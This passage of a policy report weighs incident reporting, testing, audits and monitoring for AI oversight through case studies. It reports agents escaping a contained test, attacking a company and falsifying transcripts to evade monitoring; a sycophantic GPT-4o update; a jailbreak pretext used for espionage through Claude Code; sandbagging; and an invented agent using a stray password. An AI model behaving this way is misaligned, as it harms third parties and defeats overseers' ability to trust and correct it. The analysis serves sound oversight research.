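At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out most of the law's categories.

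It is harder to say whether the deception category applies. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. METR published its findings about falsified transcripts on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. A lawyer could now argue that the agents deceived their developer to get around its monitoring. The state could answer that the falsifications were small and did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The official's answer was reasonable given what was public at the time, but it is less certain now.

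California has another channel through which developers could warn the state about unreleased models. Large developers must send the emergency office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a summary contains only what the company has understood. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

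The breach changed some positions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses it to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

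OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew, Commission officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have notified the Commission by 21 July, about a day after it made the connection and well within the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for cybersecurity breaches.

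Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the AI Act required this notice. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The Commission says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree and say that Europeans are unprotected during testing (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

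An early notice did not give the EU all the information it needed. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI has also filed an EU report on the German wiki that its agents hijacked in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

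OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs its staff had seen in May. The investigators also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The evidence of what OpenAI knew, and when, therefore comes mostly from the company itself.

### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI described the failure a week later in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

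Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, and experts tried the model by hand. It also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of users who kept the old one. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether to release a model, so it had only the experts' impression to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

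The comparison between users was a poor way to catch this fault, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training, so in effect it trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval as evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI thinks the extra reward weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

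Users exposed the problem within days by posting their conversations. In one conversation that the BBC reported, ChatGPT told someone who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A pre-deployment evaluation could have caught this with little effort. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). One approach is to ask a model for its opinion of the same text while varying what the user says about it. Suppose the model calls a poem weak 70% of the time when the user claims to dislike it, but only 20% when the user claims to have written it. The poem is the same, so the 50-percentage-point gap measures how far the model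 adjusts its opinion to please the user.

No incident reporting law now in force would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone, and the public complaints arrived before a 15-day reporting deadline would have passed. But the complaints worked because the flattery was crude and about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. A subtler bias, or one that appeared only in conversations people would be embarrassed to share, could have lasted for months. Monitoring would have needed a measure of flattery, since users' ratings favoured the flattering model. A compute register would not have shown such a small change. An auditor might have asked beforehand how OpenAI handled expert testers' misgivings. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

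### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. In November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), concluding with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

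Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions in each operation. The operators had split the attacks into tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude it was working for a security company testing defences. Some outside security researchers doubted the estimate and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check it. The estimate is Anthropic's own claim, and the company had an interest in showing both how capable its model was and how well it monitored its accounts.

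Monitoring revealed the campaign because the group used a model on Anthropic's servers, where staff could look across many requests. If the group had run a downloaded model, the victims might have noticed the intrusions but would have had little way of knowing that an AI model had done most of the work.

Testing before release could have shown that the model was good at hacking and that a false story could get past its safeguards, but it could not have identified the spies or their targets. Compute reporting would not have helped, even with know-your-customer checks on cloud providers, because the group used an existing model rather than training one. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic monitored its accounts, but would have found the campaign only by reading the right accounts in the right weeks.

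An incident report would have come after the developer found the activity, and would have been useful for warning other companies whose models the same group might try next. The rules do little to ensure such a warning. The campaign is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so it would probably not be a critical safety incident in California today. It would also not be a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026, because attackers directed the agent. The White House's broader demand would cover the campaign, but its legal force is uncertain. Anthropic published its account about two months after detecting the campaign.

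### A worm that needs no AI company

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated one that ran on freely available local models, so nobody had to train a large model to build it, and no AI company could have switched it off. Independent research revealed the danger, in effect by testing models that were already public.

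Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, consider this demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. They have a point about control, since OpenAI could shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing. But the agents attacked a real company, while the worm was a demonstration.

Their memo responds to New York's RAISE Act. They argue that a law based on training compute cannot account for agents, and that the state should consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the agents people downloaded were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

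Those criteria fit the danger better, but they are harder to apply. A hobbyist can connect a model to a new tool in an afternoon without thinking about the law, and someone would have to decide how much autonomy triggers the duty.

Matias and Zhang also want reporting to extend along the whole *deployment supply chain*, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and run it. But under EU law, developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level have no comparable duty to monitor their models or report serious incidents after release. The AI Act also doesn't require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models, according to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025).

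If criminals released such a worm, the victims would probably be the first to report it. Each might be unlikely to recognise that AI had a part in the attack, but there could be many of them. Suppose the worm hits 100 organisations and each has a 3% chance of recognising and reporting this. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

With only 10 victims, the chance would be about 26%. This assumes that the victims' chances are independent, which is optimistic if they all use the same security software. Even so, the calculation shows why a reporting channel open to everybody suits this case better than a duty on a few developers. The report would need to reach someone who could connect it with other reports, and existing channels for reporting cyberattacks may not include a question about AI.

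The memo also argues that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. It warns that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify their own records, which lends this warning some support. The memo also calls for common standards for reports and later analysis. These would make it easier to compare different investigators' findings, but a falsified log can still meet such standards.

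### Dependence that builds over months

Some harm builds up gradually and can't be tied to a specific date. For example, a person might talk to a chatbot every evening, come to rely on it and see friends less often, though there may be nothing wrong with any single conversation.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

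Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to establishing causation in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). In trials with more than 3,500 people, they varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its user. Models that tried moderately hard produced the most attachment, and a month of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found a benefit over about a week.

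These trials give fairly good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it within weeks. They do not establish that the attachment makes people lonelier or less healthy, and they are too short to show what happens after a year. Results may also differ for people who already feel isolated.

Incident reports are badly suited to this kind of harm. Loneliness is common, unlike a rare and distinctive drug reaction, so even a thousand reports of lonely chatbot users would not show that the chatbots caused the loneliness. There is also no moment at which a 72-hour deadline could begin.

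A trial before release can measure early attachment, but it may be too small to include the people most at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. A trial with 981 participants would be expected to include one or two such people, with about a 23% chance of including none. Developers also replace models every few months, so a year-long trial would often finish after the model was out of use.

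Monitoring covers many more users. A developer can see how long people talk and whether they return every night, but it cannot see whether they have stopped calling their friends. It could learn more by giving a random half of willing users a version that encourages breaks, then surveying both halves over several months. Because the split is random, lonely people's heavier use of chatbots would not bias the comparison. A company that profits from heavy use might not want to run this experiment or publish the result, so an auditor could check whether it had. Independent researchers could run similar studies but would need companies to share usage data.

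### The cases compared

In the table, "would detect" means the instrument could have revealed the event, or the danger behind it, with methods already available. "Might detect" means detection would have depended on a wider rule, a well-chosen question or someone recognising what they saw. Monitoring includes a developer's monitoring of internal use, and the last row combines employees with outside researchers and users.

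| Instrument | Hugging Face breach | Flattering update | Espionage campaign | Self-spreading program | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Might detect: staff saw signs from late May, but only a near-miss duty would have covered them | Might detect: users complained within days, though no law clearly required a report | Might detect: victims could report break-ins, but might not know about the AI | Might detect: many victims could report, but no developer could | Could not detect: there is no event, and loneliness is too common for reports to show a cause |
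| Pre-deployment evaluation | Might detect: only if testers examined the internal version without its usual safeguards | Would detect: tests for sycophancy already existed | Might detect: testers could find the hacking skill and the weak safeguard, but not the spies | Might detect: anyone can test open models, but the danger depends on the software around them | Might detect: short trials can show attachment, but not its effects over years |
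| Compute reporting | Could not detect: it would show that the model existed, not what its agents did | Could not detect: the update took too little compute | Could not detect: the spies trained nothing | Could not detect: it needed no large training run | Could not detect: training compute has no bearing on how a person uses a chatbot |
| Third-party audit | Might detect: a list of monitored activities would have shown the gap | Might detect: an auditor could ask how the company treats testers' doubts | Could not detect: an auditor checks that the company watches accounts and does not watch them itself | Could not detect: there is no company to audit | Might detect: an auditor could check whether the company studies long-term effects |
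| Monitoring | Would detect: the agents wrote openly about what they were doing | Might detect: users' ratings looked good, so it would take a measure of flattery | Would detect: this is how Anthropic found it | Could not detect: no developer can see models on other people's computers | Might detect: logs show heavy use, but not its effect on someone's life |
| Employees and outsiders | Might detect: an internal team saw the signs, but had to recognise their importance | Would detect: anyone could try the model, and users soon noticed | Might detect: security firms could trace the intrusions, but perhaps not to a model | Would detect: researchers built and published the demonstration | Might detect: long studies are possible, but companies hold the data on use |

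Hindsight makes every instrument in this table look more effective. Before the GPT-4o update in early 2025, OpenAI could have tested for hundreds of faults other than sycophancy, and it had no way of knowing that sycophancy would matter. The staff on call had to judge the alarm of 27 June 2026 without knowing about the break-in two weeks later, which makes the alarm look decisive now. "Would detect" also doesn't account for false alarms, since a monitor sensitive enough to catch the agents might have interrupted many harmless tests.

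The choice of cases adds to the problem, because all five became known and the table cannot include any failures that every instrument missed. A fairer test would have regulators write down in advance which events they expect each instrument to catch, then check those predictions against new incidents.

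## Whether incident reporting can replace the other instruments

No single instrument would have caught all five of those cases, but a government with little money may still want to spend most of it on one. Incident reporting is the natural candidate because it costs little to start and doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. Gailmard and colleagues, who make one of the fullest cases for incident reporting, call it a complement to testing before release, so the argument that it could replace testing goes further than theirs. That argument is still worth considering because a legislature short of funds could end up relying on reports without having decided to.

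### Harms that appear only in use

The argument for relying mainly on incident reports has four premises:

1. Many harms depend on who uses a model and for what, so they appear only after release.
2. Testers therefore can't find these harms beforehand, and officials can't write licence conditions that prevent them.
3. Users, victims and companies will notice the harms, and a reporting system can collect what they notice without a list made in advance.
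4. An authority can run such a system with roughly the staff and powers it has now, while the alternatives need much more.

There is good evidence that harms depend on context. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of device malfunctions, drug reactions and confusing labels through the same reporting systems, without having specified any of them in advance. They add that an event triggers the report. A company that writes a periodic statement of its own risks can choose what to mention, but it has less choice once something has happened.

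The premise about staff and powers draws on Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined four other proposals for regulating AI in the United States, and asked of each whether the technical methods exist and whether federal agencies could carry it out. They found problems with all four:

- Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody has, such as a forecast of a system's effects on society.
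- Registration may use criteria that don't track risk, and an agency could face a flood of registrations as well as evasion.
- Licensing needs standards that make sense for every use of a model. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, adds that setting up the agency and its criteria could take years, and that the burden could leave the market to a few rich companies.
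- Auditing needs agreed criteria and independent auditors, and it is expensive.

Few AI experts work in government, and fewer than 1% of people who completed a PhD in AI in 2022 went into public service. This shortage makes the other instruments harder to use, but Guha and colleagues consider incident reporting flexible and feasible for agencies with limited technical capacity.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives, because an authority can open a reporting channel cheaply but needs investigators to act on the reports. Guha and colleagues make the same point about disclosure, which looks cheap until somebody has to verify what companies disclose. They cite a study of accounting rules in which the benefits of disclosure were concentrated in places that had increased enforcement at the same time. Incident reporting would probably be similarly disappointing if nobody followed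 up the reports. Guha and colleagues' next recommendation after incident reporting is third-party auditing, with an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

The history of drug regulation also counts against relying on reports alone. In the 1930s, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. A 1962 law then required them to report adverse reactions to the FDA and to prove that their drugs work. The best-known model for AI incident reporting was therefore added to a system that already required safety testing, and a country that copied only the reporting would leave out half of that system.

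Cars are a better precedent for the argument. American manufacturers can sell a new car model without prior approval if they certify that it meets federal standards, and the regulator relies heavily on defect reports and recalls. But a manufacturer can recall a defective car, whereas an incident report may identify a problem in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw from use. Reporting comes closest to replacing pre-deployment tests where the harm is modest and the company can still change or switch off the product.

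Under-reporting gives a rough idea of what "modest" has to mean. In the invented example earlier, 168 of every 1,000 events led to a usable report. If events are independent, an authority will receive its first usable report of a given problem after about six events on average (1 ÷ 0.168). If it needs three similar reports to recognise a pattern, that will take about 18 events. With the 6% reporting rate typical of drug side effects, the figures are about 17 and 50. Eighteen mistaken forms on a government website would be tolerable if they revealed that agents make this mistake.

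### When the first event is one too many

Eighteen attacks on hospitals would be intolerable, and for the worst dangers even one event is too many. The case for putting tests first is that some failures, such as a model helping someone to release a dangerous pathogen, could do more damage than any later lesson would make up for. A test can show that a model has the relevant ability before the model is released, whereas a report of harm can only come after the harm. For such failures, governments would need tests first, and reports of harm could at best help to prevent a second catastrophe.

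This stems from the *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting while society is exposed. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while researchers need time to gather evidence about risks and legislatures usually take years to pass a major law. The dilemma is most acute for the risks that scientists understand least, which include most of the catastrophic ones.

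A government that relies on reports of harm has to wait for harm to occur before it gets evidence. Tests partly avoid this delay because researchers can choose when to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, presents that law as another way to avoid it. Companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check their claims, and later policies draw on the evidence. But three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already suffered harm, so most of its early evidence will have to come from the companies' frameworks and risk summaries. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

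Pre-deployment testers have to guess what to test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A tester who hadn't thought of this would have recorded the model as safe. What a red team finds depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks it makes and which tools the model can use, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. In some experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

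Guesses can also overstate the danger. Guha and colleagues recall that a breakthrough in synthetic biology in 2010 led commentators to warn of amateurs making bioweapons at home, but the predicted disasters did not happen. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Those were the chatbots of 2023, and by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help. The comparison still shows that a useful test has to measure what a model adds to what people could already find.

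Neither problem rescues the idea of waiting for reports. Suppose the testers' list covers 60% of the ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe, weighted by how likely each is, and their tests reveal the danger in 70% of those. They would catch

0.6 × 0.7 = 42%

of potential catastrophes in time. Reports of completed catastrophes would catch none of the first ones. Even a poor test wins this comparison, provided that somebody acts on the result and that testing doesn't cost more than the danger justifies. If catastrophes of this kind are extremely unlikely, that last condition could fail, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are.

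The testers' lists are also alike. Most companies' safety frameworks sensibly concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that act autonomously, so a danger missing from one company's list is likely to be missing from the others too. In this example, 58% of potential catastrophes would still get through.

### Near misses as a warning

Supporters of incident reporting respond to this by proposing to collect near misses. Severe failures are rare, but many smaller ones come before them. If companies report the smaller ones and fix their causes, severe failures should become rarer, and nobody has to guess in advance what to test. This reasoning assumes that small and severe failures have the same causes.

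The classic support for it is a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published in 1931. He reported that of every 330 accidents, one caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. At that rate, a factory would have about a 40% chance of getting through 300 accidents without a major injury ((329/330)^300 ≈ 0.40), so a long run without one is weak evidence of safety.

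Safety specialists have since criticised both the ratio and how people have used it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, could not find the records behind the numbers, so nobody can check them. He also argued that reducing minor accidents does not reduce severe ones in proportion, because many severe accidents have different causes. Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, so applying his ratio to every mishap in a factory or an industry goes well beyond what he claimed.

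The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows the danger of replacing other oversight instruments with incident reporting. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The year before, the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever, around a third of the industry average. But that rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because a refinery can prevent most falls and cuts without preventing its towers from being overfilled. The rate also excluded deaths, including those of three people killed in accidents at the site that year.

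The Texas City refinery had relevant near misses before the accident, so the case doesn't discredit near misses altogether. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower had run abnormally full in most of its start-ups over the previous five years. The same vent system had also released flammable vapour several times in the decade before. The refinery's managers were watching a measure that didn't capture these warnings.

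A practical test is whether fixing the cause of a small failure would also make a severe one less likely. The benefit depends on how many severe failures share causes with near misses. If a company halves its near misses by removing their causes, and those causes account for every severe failure, severe failures should fall by about half. If those causes account for only a fifth of severe failures, the fall should be about 10%.

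For AI, nobody has measured this overlap. Judging by the mechanisms, some near misses look much more informative than others:

| Near miss | Severe failure it might precede | Do they share a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in a supposedly isolated test reaches the internet but harms nobody | Agents attack outside systems | Very plausibly: the isolation fails in the same way |
| An agent falsifies its own records or gets around a monitor | A developer loses control of a model without noticing | Plausibly: the same behaviour defeats the same oversight |
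| An intruder reaches a model's weights but fails to copy them | Theft of the weights | Very plausibly: the security gap is the same |
| A tester's jailbreak produces dangerous instructions | Someone builds a weapon with a model's help | Partly: the safeguard is the same, but the builder also needs materials and skill |
| A model files a form on a real website during an exercise | An agent damages a real system that it treats as part of an exercise | Partly: the misjudgement is similar, though far more has to go wrong |
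| A chatbot invents a court case | Any of the above | Probably not |

The Hugging Face breach offers some evidence for the first row, though it is one case, judged with hindsight. OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet in May, weeks before they attacked a real company through the same kind of opening.

The argument applies less well to deliberate misuse. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim describe how a hazard in the system combines with a situation in the outside world to produce either a near miss or harm. A model that could help build a weapon is a hazard, but it produces no near miss until someone who wants to build one uses it. If the attempt fails in a private laboratory, the authority may never hear of it. A test deliberately combines the hazard and the situation under conditions that limit the damage. The advantage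 of near misses is that they come from situations nobody thought to test.

Wei and Heim also cite *normal accident theory*, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, partly because small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. A company might investigate each near miss correctly and still not see what two of them would do together. This is a reason to have somebody look at reports across companies, but even excellent near-miss reporting would leave some severe failures without a recognisable warning.

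### Several imperfect instruments

If every instrument misses something, a government could use several and hope that they miss different things. Few dangers would then get past them all, but only if each instrument catches a fair share of dangers, their failures are unrelated, and somebody acts on a warning from any one of them.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they describe the same idea for safeguards, which they call *defence-in-depth*. They illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in another. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing work together against infection in this way, although none is fully effective. The comparison fits oversight instruments less well because, unlike a mask, a test result or an incident report blocks nothing until a person responds to it.

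The numbers depend heavily on whether the failures are unrelated. Suppose tests and incident reports each miss 20% of dangers. If their failures are independent, together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that in one case in ten, a shared cause defeats both. Each instrument still misses 20% overall, so it must miss a share *m* of the remaining cases such that

0.1 + 0.9 × m = 0.2,

which gives m = 1/9, or about 11%. The share that both miss is then

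0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%.

Nearly three times as many dangers get through, although neither instrument has become any worse. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Adding more instruments with the same weakness barely helps:

| Instruments | Share of dangers that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Two, with independent failures | 4% |
| Two, with the shared cause | 11.1% |
| Three equally good ones, all with the shared cause | 10.1% |
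| Two with the shared cause, plus an independent one that misses half of all dangers | 5.6% |

The last row is the most useful for a government choosing what to fund. In that row, adding a mediocre instrument that fails for different reasons does much more good than adding a third good one that fails for the same reason. Gailmard and colleagues describe a real example from medicine. Researchers at RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators that began in 1998, investigated cases themselves instead of waiting for reports. They found harmful reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners that clinical trials and the ordinary reporting system had both missed.

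In AI oversight, the most important shared cause of failure is probably that a developer's staff don't recognise that an event matters. They then won't report it, build a test for it, mention it in a summary of internal risks or point it out to an auditor. OpenAI's staff had an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and advised that the test could continue. At that point, a reporting duty, an internal risk assessment and a briefing for officials would all have depended on that mistaken judgement.

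A company whose models all stay below a compute threshold can also escape several oversight duties at once. California, New York and Illinois each apply a single threshold to incident reports, safety frameworks and, in Illinois, audits.

Another weak point is that monitors, auditors and incident investigators often read the same logs, so an agent that falsifies a log could mislead all of them. They may also read the logs in similar ways, since people increasingly use AI models to search transcripts. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models process information similarly, so replacing one company's model with another's may add less independence than it appears to. Companies can also share an evaluator. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect what outsiders learn about both.

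In the example, the second instrument misses 56% of the dangers that the first one misses, compared with 20% if the two were independent. A regulator can look for this kind of overlap in its own data by taking the incidents that surfaced only through journalists or victims and checking how many the tests also missed. If the tests missed a much larger share of these incidents than of others, the two instruments probably share a weakness. This check would not cover dangers that nobody has found.

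Critics can also object that more instruments mean more false alarms. If two instruments each raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, independently of each other, at least one of them will do so in almost 10%, and the same few experts have to sort out both. People may also take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. These are good reasons to add only instruments that fail differently, but not to rely on one, because a government with a single instrument cannot notice what it misses. In practice the instruments are also less separate than this calculation assumes. Guha and colleagues observe that a requirement to publish benchmark results can work like an audit, and that government review of audits before release can work like a licence.

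### What the economics of liability adds

Economists have studied a related choice, between safety rules that apply before harm and liability that makes a company pay afterwards. In 1984, Steven Shavell set out four considerations for making that choice. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, and it is often cheaper to run because courts become involved only after harm. Safety rules work better when a company couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause, or might never be sued for it.

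The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but a developer that considered only its own finances would turn it down.

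The point about assets also applies to reporting and testing, although it wasn't made about either. Even an accurate report after a catastrophe wouldn't fix a deterrent that had been too weak beforehand, which strengthens the case for testing early where the possible damage is enormous.

Reporting also changes two of Shavell's considerations. Companies escape lawsuits more easily when nobody knows what happened, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread among developers, businesses and users. Good incident reports make such harms easier to trace, which helps liability work. They also narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and officials, which makes better safety rules possible. Reporting therefore complements both liability and safety rules.

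Shavell expected that governments would often do best to use safety rules and liability together. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson added in 1990 that liability alone can lead companies to take too little care or too much when they can't be sure what standard of care a court will apply. A safety rule can correct this, and it can be less strict alongside liability than it would have to be on its own.

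Their model concerns how much care a company takes, not what an authority learns, so the result doesn't directly apply to tests and incident reports. But it suggests a reasonable way to divide the work between them. If a company can repair and pay for the harm its AI model causes, a government with dependable reporting could probably accept lighter testing before release. It would have much less reason to do so if the harm were more than any company could repair or pay for.

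## How laws and proposals combine the instruments

A government that uses several oversight instruments gets more from each one if the people who run them share their findings. Testers can learn from incidents what to try next, and developers can learn from test results what to watch for once people are using the model. Officials can use a register of large training runs to see which companies should be filing reports, and auditors can check whether those reports are complete. If many incidents involve models below a compute threshold, legislators have a reason to lower it.

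Companies already use some incidents to improve their own testing. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built new tests modelled on what had gone wrong. Other developers benefit only if someone shares the lessons with them.

### One incident, from report to rule

Everything in this example is invented. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One day a supplier's website rejects the agent's login, so the agent finds a retired employee's password in an old email, gets in with it and pays the invoice. Nobody loses money, but a clerk notices the login. In a well-connected system, this would follow:

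1. The wholesaler tells the authority and the model's developer what happened, and keeps the agent's logs.
2. The developer searches its own records and finds 14 more cases at nine other customers. It sends the authority a report on all 15, with the model's version, its instructions and the transcripts.
3. The authority removes the customers' names and sends a description to a government testing institute and to other developers.
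4. The institute builds a test in which an agent's login fails while somebody else's password is within reach. The developer's model uses the password in 60 of 200 runs, and a competitor's model does so in 24.
5. The institute sends both companies the results. Each adds an alarm for logins with passwords that nobody gave the agent. The competitor's alarm leads it to six cases it had missed, and it reports them.
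6. The authority compares the reports with its register of large training runs. Of the eight companies listed, three have reported nothing of this kind. It asks them what they log, and one turns out to keep no record of its agents' logins.
7. An auditor reads a random sample of logs at the other five companies to estimate how many cases they left out.
8. After a year the authority has 40 reports of borrowed passwords, 11 of them about models below the compute threshold. It asks the legislature to extend the reporting duty to any developer whose agents can log in to other people's systems.

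The alarms have to stay on after the developer repairs its model. Even if the repaired model passed all 200 runs of the same test, it could still be using stray passwords in up to 1.5% of such situations, by the 3/n rule (at about 95% confidence).

The 11 reports about smaller models must have come from customers or victims, because the developers of those models had no duty to report. If the authority accepted reports only from companies above the threshold, it would never receive evidence that the threshold was too high.

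### "Trust but verify" in California

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and the state could check it through outside evaluators with legal protection, employees free to speak up and a system for reporting harm.

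They present these policies as a package, without endorsing a particular bill, and want some of the policies to produce evidence for later rules. Incident reports might show, for instance, that an existing regulator has the power to deal with a problem, or that no regulator does. They also advise legislators to state the purpose of a threshold and keep a way to change it, possibly by replacing compute with another measure.

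SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it left out SB 1047's annual third-party audits, its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The bill also set no particular standard for the companies' disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company with a minimal safety plan can comply by describing it accurately.

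Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 assessment, is more favorable to SB 53 and calls it a critical first step. But it says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over developing their successors. It also raises the questions of which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

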